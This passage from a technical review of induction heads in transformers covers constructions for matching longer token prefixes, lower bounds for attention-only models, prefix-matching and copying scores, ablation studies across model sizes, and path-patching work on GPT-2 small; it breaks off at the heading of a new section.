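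The circuit works on long sequences only if the true lag receives the most evidence on average. In the 2025 paper, D'Angelo and colleagues prove this for two candidate lags and for lags whose tokens are independent. They support the general case with simulations but do not prove it.

The selective induction head is presented as a generalisation of the ordinary one, but it does not meet either definition of an induction head used so far. It does not depend on a match between two tokens, and it raises the logits of the tokens that usually follow the attended token, which need not include the attended token itself. It resembles an induction head in how it finds the token to attend to, because earlier layers write information to the residual stream that a later head uses to locate that token. Like the pointer-arithmetic circuit, the circuit as built needs a model that keeps positions in the residual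 stream, because some of this information consists of position vectors.

### From two-token matches to heads inserted in language models

Another trained model also matches two tokens, but its first steps are arranged differently. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used strings generated by random finite automata, machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. Each sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to continue them. The automata used for testing did not appear in training.

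In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. In sequence, they can give each position the identities of the two tokens before it. The circuit of D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues does this with two heads in the same layer, one of which attends two places back. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the last two tokens. In one sequence that ended in "n h", for example, it attended to the token after each earlier "n h". It did not pick out positions where the automaton had been in the same state, as a head might if the model had inferred the automaton.

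Akyürek and colleagues supplement these readings of attention maps with two other kinds of evidence. They trained probes to recover statistics from the residual stream. Transformers encoded the proportions in which symbols had followed the last one or two symbols better than recurrent and convolutional models did, but had no clear advantage for raw counts. We would expect this if the information comes from attention averages, since a softmax over equal matches gives the same result for 3 cases out of 4 as for 300 out of 400.

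Akyürek and colleagues also compared predictions using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A 12-layer transformer was 0.21 away from a model that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, and 0.36 away from the true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that learned to combine the next-symbol proportions for matches of zero, one and two symbols. A two-layer transformer was closer to counting based on the last symbol (0.20) than on the last two (0.25). Soft context matching also amounts to a learned combination of match lengths, though they did not test for that mechanism.

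They then built the matching rule directly into other models. An inserted n-gram head has fixed attention, spread equally over all tokens that followed an earlier copy of the last $n$ tokens:

$$A_{ij} \propto [\,x_{i-r+1} = x_{j-r} \text{ for } r = 1, \dots, n\,], \qquad \text{output}_i = W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_j A_{ij} h_j .$$

(The published formula starts one token further back on both sides, which would exclude the current token from the comparison.) Only the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trainable. The head works without a previous-token head because it compares the input tokens directly. It counts only full matches, like the circuit at very large β.

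Akyürek and colleagues added such heads as extra layers to transformers, recurrent models and convolutional models with 340 million parameters and trained them on SlimPajama, a large public collection of text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%, which implies a starting value of about 17 and a drop in loss of about 0.07 per token. The extra parameters are unlikely to explain much of this improvement, because a head has only $2d^2$ parameters in a model of dimension $d$. For $d = 1{,}024$, that would be about 2 million, or 0.6% of the total.

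The result shows that exact matches carry information these models did not fully use on their own. This does not mean that ordinary language models of this size contain heads that match two or more tokens, since a transformer that had already learned good ones would have gained less from the insertion.

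## How many layers and heads a longer match needs

The n-gram heads that Akyürek and colleagues inserted compare whole strings of tokens, which an ordinary attention head can't do. An ordinary head can match four preceding tokens only if earlier layers have already copied those four tokens to each candidate's position, and the last four tokens of the text to the final position.

In the text A B C D E … Z A B C D, the model should predict E next. The key at E must encode the four tokens before it. The query at the final D must encode the same four tokens, but D is now the current token and the others are one to three places back. Several constructions do this for any prefix length $k$, and they differ mainly in how they pack the tokens together. All of them let the match score grow very large, so the last head attends only to exact matches and the model predicts by counting. Below, $k = 4$,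 $S$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is the text length.

### One head for each token

The circuit in the previous section gives each lag its own first-layer head and its own block of the residual stream, so $k = 4$ needs four of these heads. With equal weights, a full match scores 4β and a context with one wrong token scores 3β.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives the weights for an attention-only version without layer normalisation. It needs a residual stream of width $(k+2)S + k + 1$, or $6S + 5$ for $k = 4$. Each further token in the prefix requires another head and $S + 1$ more coordinates. If each weight has a number of bits proportional to $\log T$, the error is of order $1/T$.

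### Doubling the span with each layer

A deeper attention-only model can manage with one head per layer. At the final D, the first head divides its attention equally between D and the C before it, and stores the sum D + C in a new block. The second head divides its attention between the current position and the one two places back, where the stream holds B and B + A. It adds these to the current blocks, so the stream now contains

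$$D,\qquad D + C,\qquad D + B,\qquad D + C + B + A .$$

A linear map can recover each token and its place from these sums. For example, adding the first and fourth sums and subtracting the second and third leaves A. This is V-composition, since the first layer copies A to B's position and the second layer copies it from there.

Two layers are enough for the query, but the key at E also needs the token four places back. A third layer retrieves that token by attending four places back, which extends the span to eight tokens, and a fourth layer performs the match. The width is at most $2k(S+1) + S$, which is $9S + 8$ for $k = 4$, and the precision is the same as before.

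Rajaraman and colleagues put the number of layers at $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, which is three for $k = 4$. This count seems to leave out the matching layer, because the formula gives one layer for $k = 1$ while their construction for that case has two. With the matching layer included, a prefix of 100 tokens needs eight layers with one head each, compared with 100 heads in the first layer of the two-layer circuit.

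### Four tokens in one weighted sum

The main theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues shows that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$, if the model also has layer normalisation. The first head attends to the current token and the three before it, with weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 : 27. The oldest token gets the most weight. At the final D, the head writes

$$u = \tfrac{1}{40}\,(D + 3C + 9B + 27A).$$

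This one vector records all four tokens in order, even if some are the same, because each sum of distinct powers of three comes from only one set of powers. The second layer's head uses the same ratios for the tokens one to four places back, so its output $v$ at E equals $u$. The third head has to find the positions where $v$ equals the final $u$.

A plain dot product would often give the wrong position the highest score. The true match scores $(1 + 9 + 81 + 729)/1600 \approx 0.51$, but a token preceded by A A A A has $v = A$ and scores $27/40 \approx 0.68$. Layer normalisation solves this by rescaling both vectors to length 1, so that the true match scores 1 and the false candidate scores 0.94.

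Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which would distort the vectors. The construction therefore stores a negative copy of every vector beside the original, which makes the mean zero. The feed-forward blocks only select which coordinates to normalise.

The width is $6S + 3$ for every $k$, or double that with the negative copies. This is no narrower than separate blocks at $k = 4$, but it is narrower for long prefixes. However, this design needs more precision. A candidate preceded by A B C A instead of A B C D scores 0.9993, so giving the true match 19 times as much attention requires a β of about 4,400. With one head per token, a β of 2.9 is enough. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the normalised vectors of two different contexts are at least $3^{-k}$ apart. They estimate that using on the order of $\log T + k$ bits per weight keeps the error at order $1/T$.

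This packing also handles partial matches badly. It gives a score of 0.89 to a candidate preceded by A F G H, which shares only the oldest token, but 0.11 to one preceded by F B C D, which shares the three most recent tokens. The models that D'Angelo and colleagues trained on related contexts favored the second kind of candidate over the first. The weighted sum is therefore better suited to exact counting than to falling back on shorter matches.

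### Two layers with one head each

The two weighted sums do not depend on each other, so two heads in the same layer can compute them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses this to reduce the construction to two layers, with two heads in the first. It then shows that a feed-forward block can replace one of those heads.

The remaining first-layer head computes $v$ at every position. At the final D, this covers C, B, A and the Z before them:

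$$v = \tfrac{1}{40}\,(C + 3B + 9A + 27Z).$$

The query needs $u$, which covers the same window moved forward by one place. The two are related by

$$u = 3v + \tfrac{1}{40}\,(D - 81Z).$$

Multiplying $v$ by 3 gives C, B and A their correct weights, and D is already in the residual stream. The feed-forward block has to identify Z so that the model can subtract it.

Z is easy to find because its coefficient in $v$ is at least 27/40, while any other token's is at most 13/40. Subtracting a threshold such as 1/2 from each coefficient and setting negative values to zero with a ReLU leaves only Z's coordinate. Layer normalisation then rescales that coordinate to a fixed size. A linear step computes $u$, and the second attention layer compares normalised vectors as before.

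The two-layer construction has the same width and precision as the three-layer one but fewer parameters. With a vocabulary of five tokens and texts of 128 tokens, the paper's formulas give 14,190 parameters for two layers and 20,724 for three.

| Construction | Layers | First-layer heads | Width at k = 4 | Bits per weight, order | Other parts it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per token | 2 | 4 | 6S + 5 | log T | none |
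| Doubling | 4 | 1 | at most 9S + 8 | log T | none |
| Two weighted sums, in successive layers | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | layer normalisation |
| Two weighted sums, in the same layer | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | layer normalisation |
| One weighted sum, shifted | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k | layer normalisation and feed-forward block |

(The last three widths leave out the negative copies.)

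### What attention alone cannot do

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound for attention-only models. They assume that in every layer before the last, the attention weights depend only on positions and not on which tokens occupy them. Under this assumption, a two-layer model with one head per layer cannot contain an induction head of prefix length four or more. They define such a head as one whose attention to a position is highest exactly when the $k$ tokens before that position equal the last $k$ tokens of the text. More generally, a model with $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ and $L$ layers in total cannot contain one if

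$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \;\le\; k - 2 .$$

A short argument shows why one head fails at $k = 4$. Suppose the text uses only two tokens, written +1 and −1. Let $y$ be the four tokens before a candidate and $x$ the last four tokens of the text, and keep all other tokens fixed. The first-layer head writes one weighted average into the candidate's position, so the key depends on $y$ only through a single number $t$. Everything in the score is linear in $x$, so it has the form

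$$\text{score} = (a + t\,b)\cdot x + \text{terms without } x ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fixed vectors with four coordinates. For a given $y$, the score is highest when $x$ has the same signs as $a + tb$. An induction head therefore needs $a + tb$ to have the same signs as $y$, for all 16 possible strings $y$. But as $t$ varies, $a + tb$ moves along a straight line, and each coordinate changes sign at most once. The line passes through at most five of the 16 sign patterns.

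This argument also rules out one head for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, where the line reaches only three of the four patterns and four of the eight. The published proof uses a looser count, so its theorem starts at $k = 4$. With more heads, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, but any such space with fewer than four dimensions misses at least one of the 16 patterns for $k = 4$, so a two-layer attention-only model needs four heads. With one head per layer, the key can contain at most $2^{L-1} - 1$ independent averages of the earlier tokens, so $k = 4$ requires four layers. Under the assumption, neither attention-only construction can be made smaller.

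The two-layer construction with a feed-forward block is consistent with this. Its first head attends by position alone, so it satisfies the assumption, but the model is not attention-only. The argument holds only if the residual stream is a linear function of the tokens, and the ReLU that isolates Z and the division by a vector's length are non-linear. Layer normalisation alone lets two first-layer heads handle any $k$.

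The assumption is only partly realistic. In a two-layer attention-only model trained on a Markov chain of order 1, Rajaraman and colleagues found that the first layer's attention varied little across 100 sequences. In models with more heads, trained on chains of order 2 and 3, some heads varied more. They suspect those models had not finished training. The previous-token head that Redwood Research tested clearly depended on the tokens. The bound also applies only to predictions made with this kind of induction head. An attention-only model might obtain the counts another way, although every construction in the paper uses such a head.

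### Approximate matches and other kinds of similarity

Wang and colleagues ask how closely a two-layer transformer can approximate a longer match. Their target is again a softmax average over earlier tokens, but the score now compares the last $n-1$ tokens with the $n-1$ tokens before each candidate, so a prefix length of four means $n = 5$. Strings can again match without being identical. In their example, "Mr D" and "Mrs D" both match "The D", and the head copies "urs".

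They prove that a model with $H$ heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks can approximate this target with an error of at most

$$\left(\frac{C}{H}\right)^{q}, \qquad C \text{ of order } nq^2 ,$$

for any positive integer $q$ and texts of any length. If each token is a vector of dimension $d$, the model has width $nd$, or $5d$ here. At $q = 2$, doubling the number of heads cuts the bound to a quarter. A larger $q$ makes the bound fall faster but also raises $C$, and the bound is only useful once $H$ exceeds $C$. For a fixed $q$, the number of heads needed therefore grows in proportion to $n$.

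The error comes from the penalty that each head subtracts for every step back, which prevents a single head from isolating the token two places back. Several heads together can isolate it approximately. For example, a head with a penalty of 3 gives the previous token a weight of 0.950 and the one before it 0.047. Subtracting 0.950 times the output of a head with a much larger penalty removes the previous token. The output matrix then has to enlarge the remainder about 21 times, and about 5% of the token three places back remains mixed in. The constructions of Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by giving each distance its own positional vector.

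A second theorem allows almost any well-behaved function to measure the similarity of two strings. Such a function could, for instance, add a bonus only when all four tokens match, which a sum of separate comparisons cannot do. The attention score is still a dot product, so the feed-forward blocks must turn each string into features whose dot product approximates the function. This adds a second error term, proportional to

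$$\frac{T^{\,1/(1+2\alpha)}}{M^{\,\alpha/(1+3\alpha)}},$$

where $M$ is the width of the feed-forward blocks and α measures how well-behaved the function is. Extra heads do not reduce this term. At α = 1, halving it takes blocks 16 times as wide, and keeping it constant for texts ten times as long takes blocks about 22 times as wide. The guarantee is also weaker than the first theorem's because it limits the root-mean-square error over texts instead of the worst case.

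### Which constructions training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they do not show that training finds them. The clearest evidence of what training finds is for one head per token. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on chains of order 2, and one first-layer head copied from one place back while the other copied from two places back. The model had the non-linear parts required to combine both tokens in one head as a weighted sum, but it did not need to do so because it had two heads.

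When only one head is available, training seems to produce something closer to the weighted sum. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports attention maps from a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on chains of order 3. In the first layer, attention rose steadily over the three preceding tokens and dropped to zero beyond them. The construction has the same pattern, with weights of about 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. The second layer attended mostly to exact matches. The rows of these chains were independent, so the model lost little by ranking partial matches badly. The maps do not show whether the feed-forward block finds the oldest token and subtracts it.

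The paper also proves that gradient descent can find an induction head, but only for $k = 1$. The proof starts with an optimal feed-forward block and trains only the first layer's positional scores and the scale of the second layer's match, in two separate stages. A one-token prefix requires no packing or window shifting, so the result gives little evidence about whether gradient descent can learn longer matches.

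For longer prefixes, the evidence is mostly about loss. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer on chains with two possible tokens. Averaged over three runs, two layers came close to the best possible loss at $k = 4$, and three layers did so at $k = 8$. Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only models with one head per layer, and these never did better than matching one token. The straight-line argument predicts this difference if the first layer attends by position. But a low loss does not show which circuit a model uses, and the trained models added learned position vectors to the stream, while the constructions use relative positions.

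None of these experiments shows successive layers attending one, two and four places back, as they would in the doubling construction. The nearest case is the eight-layer model that Akyürek and colleagues trained, where two previous-token heads in successive layers can each extend the span by one token instead of doubling it.

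## Measuring induction heads in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Researchers could examine every head in the small models described so far. A 40-layer language model can have 1,600 heads, so finding its induction heads requires scores that a program can compute for each head. Olsson and colleagues designed two such scores, one for each half of their behavioural definition, and applied them to 34 models.

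### The prefix-matching score

The program draws 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeats them four times after a start token. For each repeated token, it records how much attention the head gives to the tokens that followed earlier copies. The score is the average over all repeated tokens and ten such texts. (The paper's appendix says the tokens that "preceded" the earlier copies, a slip similar to the one in the published definition.)

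In the shorter text BOS A B C A B C, a head might put 0.9 of its attention on the first B when processing the second A, 0.8 on the first C when processing the second B, and 0.7 on the second A, the token right after the first C, when processing the second C. Its score would be the average of these values, 0.8. In the full test, a head that attends equally to all positions scores about 0.03.

The recipe is unclear about how to handle several earlier copies. Each token has one target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, so the test has 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 150 attention weights to average. These weights come from only 75 tokens, and each token's total attention is one, so their plain average could never exceed 0.5. The paper reports scores of up to 0.94, so the program must either add up each token's weights first or count only one target per token.

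Using random tokens rules out learned associations and also means that each token almost always has only one match within a copy. With a vocabulary of 65,536, the chance that any token repeats among the 25 is about 0.5%. The start token gives heads a position to attend to when nothing matches. Without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored unusually low.

Recent papers often use a simpler version with two copies. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), for example, repeats $N = 50$ random tokens once after BOS and averages over 40 sequences:

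$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}.$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $j$, and BOS is at position 0. Position $t-N$ holds the earlier copy of the token at position $t$, and position $t-N+1$ holds the token that followed that copy.

### The copying score

To measure copying, the program runs the model on 25 random tokens and multiplies the head's output by the unembedding to get the head's effect on each logit. It subtracts the average effect and sets negative values to zero, leaving only the logits that the head raises more than average. It then compares the increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1.

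Suppose a head attends to B, raises B's logit by 3 and C's by 1, and lowers those of A and D by 2 each. The average is zero, so B's share of the remaining increase is 3/4. If −1 means no share and 1 means all of it, the copying score is 0.5. (The appendix gives 0.5 as the ratio's maximum before rescaling, although a plain share would reach 1. The example assumes a plain share.)

On this reading, a head that raised the logits of all 25 tokens equally would give the attended token 4% of the increase and score −0.92. A head can therefore score below 0 while raising the attended token's logit, and a score of 0 means that this token gets half of the increase.

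### The 34 models

Twenty-four of the models are small, with one to six layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Half of them have feed-forward blocks and half are attention-only. Olsson and colleagues trained one set on a mixture of web text, books and code, and another on books alone. Four more models belong to the smeared-key experiment. The other six are the full-scale models, which all have feed-forward blocks:

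| Layers | Parameters, without embeddings | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

Some heads in the full-scale models are local and can attend only within a fixed distance. The copies in the test are 25 tokens apart, so a local head with a wide enough window could score high. A high score therefore doesn't show that a head can attend across the whole context of 8,192 tokens.

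The location of the induction heads changed with model size. In the small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with feed-forward blocks, most formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers.

### What evidence exists at each size

The table shows the kinds of evidence Olsson and colleagues report and how strong they consider the overall case that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

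| | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Measure from the weights | yes | yes | computed, results not shown |
| Ablation of single heads | yes | yes | no |
| Snapshots during training | 200 | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Overall rating | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The weight-based measure is related to the eigenvalue test. For each earlier head, the researchers computed $M$, the matrix from the hand-built circuit that gives the match score for every pair of tokens. They weighted each matrix by how much its head attended to the previous token, added the matrices up, and took the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is large when tokens match themselves. As noted earlier, this measure agreed with prefix matching in small attention-only models.

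The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from the small models at different stages of training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In the attention-only models, almost all of this difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, because some tokens are predictable both from ordinary statistics and from repetition, and repetition contributes more when the model gets worse at using ordinary statistics.

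Ablation is harder to interpret when a model has feed-forward blocks, because removing a head can shift the inputs of later neurons and disrupt them, even if the head had no important role. The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, partly because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

The case for large models therefore rests mainly on timing. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose too. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on average. But each snapshot of a full-scale model was taken at twice the step count of the one before, so at most one could fall inside this window. Both changes happened between the same few snapshots, so we cannot tell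 which came first. Olsson and colleagues also point out that other circuits combining several heads could form at the same time and contribute to the improvement.

Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later reported ablations in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models.

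Yin and Steinhardt also measured accuracy on 19 tasks after ten worked examples, which is what many researchers mean by in-context learning. By this measure, the function-vector heads mattered more. When they left the strongest of these heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Whether induction heads drive in-context learning in large models therefore depends heavily on how one measures it.

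*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. The damage from removing induction heads grew with a token's position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens. The paper states that a high prefix-matching score does not show that a head is important.

### Three heads in the 40-layer model

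Olsson and colleagues selected three heads from their largest model to show what induction heads do on more complicated text.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The paper's table puts the third head in layer 8 and its text puts it in layer 26. The web version has the same disagreement, so the correct layer is unclear.)

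The first head repeats names and phrases from the opening of *Harry Potter*, and whole sentences when the researchers append them again.

Olsson and colleagues showed the second head one sentence in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. Word order differs between the languages, so the attention map only roughly followed a diagonal. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further, which would also explain its low copying score.

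The third head was tested on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. With four equally common types, uniform attention would give them about 25%. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different type.

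These are hand-picked examples, so they show that one head can do both kinds of matching but not how many induction heads do.

### The abstract-matching hypothesis

Based on such examples, Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that in large models the same kind of circuit, or a similar one, also completes A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in meaning or grammatical role. They also propose that such circuits account for most in-context learning in these models.

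The labelled lines show how this could work. Early layers might combine "March" and "fish" into the summary "month, animal" at the colon. A previous-token head would then copy this summary to the position of the label 0. At a later colon with the same summary, an induction head would match the summary to that copy and copy the 0. This would be the hand-built circuit with summaries in place of token identities. On random tokens, where no useful summary exists, the same head could instead match the tokens themselves.

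Olsson and colleagues consider two explanations for why one head would both copy literally and match abstractly. The head might follow a general rule of which literal copying is a special case, much as translating English into English is a special case of translation. Or it might copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. They had no evidence to decide between the two explanations. Their evidence for abstract matching consists of attention maps and effects on logits, and the circuit behind it remains a hypothesis.

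### What the scores miss

A head can match prefixes without copying. Olsson and colleagues found a few such heads in the 24- and 40-layer models, all with negative copying scores, and call them "anti-copying" heads. The way the copying score is calculated suggests that some of them may simply not favour the attended token. Counting induction heads by attention alone would include all of them.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searches the training data of the Pythia models, a family of public language models, for examples that promote induction heads. Prefix matching, which measures only a head's attention, identified these examples less well than a measure that also included what the head writes.

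The copying score can also miss a useful head, because it measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. If a later layer turns the head's output into a prediction, as Olsson and colleagues suspect for the translation head, the score will be low even though the prediction depends on the head.

Neither score shows how the heads are connected. The measure computed from the weights gives more information about this because it counts only K-composition with previous-token heads, but Olsson and colleagues show its results only for small models.

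The test also barely distinguishes heads that match long prefixes from heads that match short ones. A head might attend to a token only if the four tokens before it match the four most recent tokens. Such a head fails on the first three tokens of the second copy, where too little of the sequence has repeated, but can succeed on the other 72 of the 75 repeated tokens. Its score can therefore reach 0.96, almost as high as that of a head that matches one token.

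### Counting induction heads in public models

The scores form a continuum, so the number of induction heads depends on where researchers draw the line. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score. For some of their models, this gives:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Top 2%, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 6 | 48 | 1 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 24 | 384 | 8 |
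| Pythia, 1 billion | 16 | 128 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6 billion | 48 | 1,200 | 24 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |

The 2% rule makes the count of induction heads depend only on the total number of heads. Suppose 12 of the 128 heads in one model score above 0.8, but only one head does in another model of the same size. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would reveal this difference, while the 2% rule would select three heads in each model. Percentages are still useful for choosing which heads to remove in an ablation, but they don't measure how many induction heads a model has.

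Fixed thresholds are also a problem because scores depend on the length of the test. If the hand-built head with a match score of 5 had no default position to attend to, it would score about 0.82 on the test with four copies of 25 tokens and 0.67 with two copies of 50. With two copies of 1,000 tokens, it would score only 0.09, because its attention would be divided among many more positions.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two copies of a 1,000-token sequence. They report average scores across all heads of 0.26 to 0.54. Taken literally, the highest figure means that the average head in Mistral-7B gives more than half its attention to the token that follows the current token's earlier copy, about 1,000 tokens back. This is hard to reconcile with the long tail of low-scoring heads that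 Yin and Steinhardt describe, so the figures are probably not comparable with those from other papers.

Which heads score highest also depends on the type of input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, once on text and once on speech. Only 25 of the top 50 heads for text were also in the top 50 for speech. Removing the heads that ranked highly only for speech impaired in-context learning on a speech task more than removing those that ranked highly only for text.

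Bajaj and colleagues also tested the models on a much weaker repetition. They listed 500 common words in random order, repeated one from the middle of the list, and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list. If a model divided all its probability equally among the 500 words, each would get 0.002. The table gives the average probability over 5,000 random orders after the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads.

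| Instruction-tuned model | 1 head removed | 10 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0430 | 0.0359 | 0.0142 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0042 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

Removing random heads instead usually raised the probability, so the high-scoring heads in Mistral and Qwen contribute to repeating what came next. Llama barely favoured the next word even before any heads were removed, although it too has heads that pass the standard test for induction heads. One possible explanation is that Llama's heads need a longer match. In the standard test, all the recent tokens match the earlier copy, but here only one does, so such heads would score highly on the test and still not respond to a single repeated word. Bajaj and colleagues did not test this explanation.

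## GPT-2 small: which heads feed which, and how long a prefix they match

Prefix-matching and copying scores show which heads behave like induction heads, but not which earlier heads they depend on. Much of the research on these dependencies in models trained on ordinary text concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. It also has feed-forward blocks, and its residual stream carries position vectors, so both the K-composition circuit and pointer arithmetic are possible.

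Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 5.1 is the second head in the sixth layer.

| Heads | Role | How researchers identified them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads | Changing their signal to the induction heads' keys |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads | Changing their signal to later heads, then the random-token test |
| 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" induction heads with weak or spread-out attention | Changing their signal to later heads |
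| 5.1 | Induction head for longer matches | Learned features, then tests with matches of different lengths |
| 7.2, 7.10 | Induction heads (7.2 is less typical) | Learned features only |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Heads that lower the logit of an earlier token | Changing their signal to the logits |

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that the likely induction heads he found in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models also mostly began around the middle layers.

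### Path patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found GPT-2 small's previous-token heads while studying how the model does a different task, predicting which of two names comes next. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right name is "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

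Their main tool was path patching, which changes the signal on one route from a sending head to a receiving head and leaves the other routes alone. It needs a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. To test whether 4.11 affects the keys of the induction heads:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, using 4.11's output from the second sentence and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Save the keys that the induction heads would compute.
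3. Run it on the original sentence once more with those keys in place, and compute everything after them normally.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents the change from reaching the induction heads through a third head. If the margin between the two names shrinks in step 3, the route contributes to that margin. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

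They started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "Mary" and copy it. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 keep those three from attending to "John", and their values depend on heads active at the second "John". Of these, 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after it, "went". Patching the keys at "went" then identified 4.11 and 2.2, which both attend mainly to the previous token.

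After this search, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 both matched prefixes and copied, and the two previous-token heads attended mostly to the token immediately before. This agreement is good evidence for the standard circuit because the interventions had identified the heads without using this test.

They also patched the routes into the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. This bears on the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. No name repeats in the second sentence, so a duplicate-token head has no earlier copy to point to there. Patching that head's output into the queries should therefore have disrupted a match that relied on it. GPT-2 small thus seems to use K-composition in these sentences. The test could still have missed a weak contribution through the queries, because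 the induction heads affect the margin between the names only through several later steps. Larger GPT-2 models may differ.

The experiment does not show what happens between heads 4.11 and 5.5. Wang and colleagues recomputed the feed-forward blocks in step 2, so the patched route from 4.11 includes the block in layer 4, and the route from 2.2 includes three such blocks. The record of the preceding token may therefore pass through non-linear processing, unlike in the attention-only models. Wang and colleagues list multiplying out the weights among the checks they had no time for.

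Two studies from 2025 include GPT-2 models, but their measurements do not show whether head 4.11 feeds head 5.5. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses prefix-matching and copying scores, and Yin and Steinhardt remove whole groups of high-scoring heads.

### What the induction heads' output is used for

Predicting "went" after the second "John" would be useless here. Wang and colleagues report that the heads in layers 7 and 8 instead use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 to locate the first appearance of the repeated name. The researchers expected this output to encode the distance between the two mentions.

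Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, revised this, proposing that the signal mainly records whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with those from a sentence that had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions. The model kept 93% of its margin, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 44%.

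Ordinary copying could supply part of this signal. An induction head that attends to the token after the first "John" copies "and" from "John and Mary went" but "went" from "Mary and John went", and later heads can learn to use this difference in its output.

### Testing a complete set of routes

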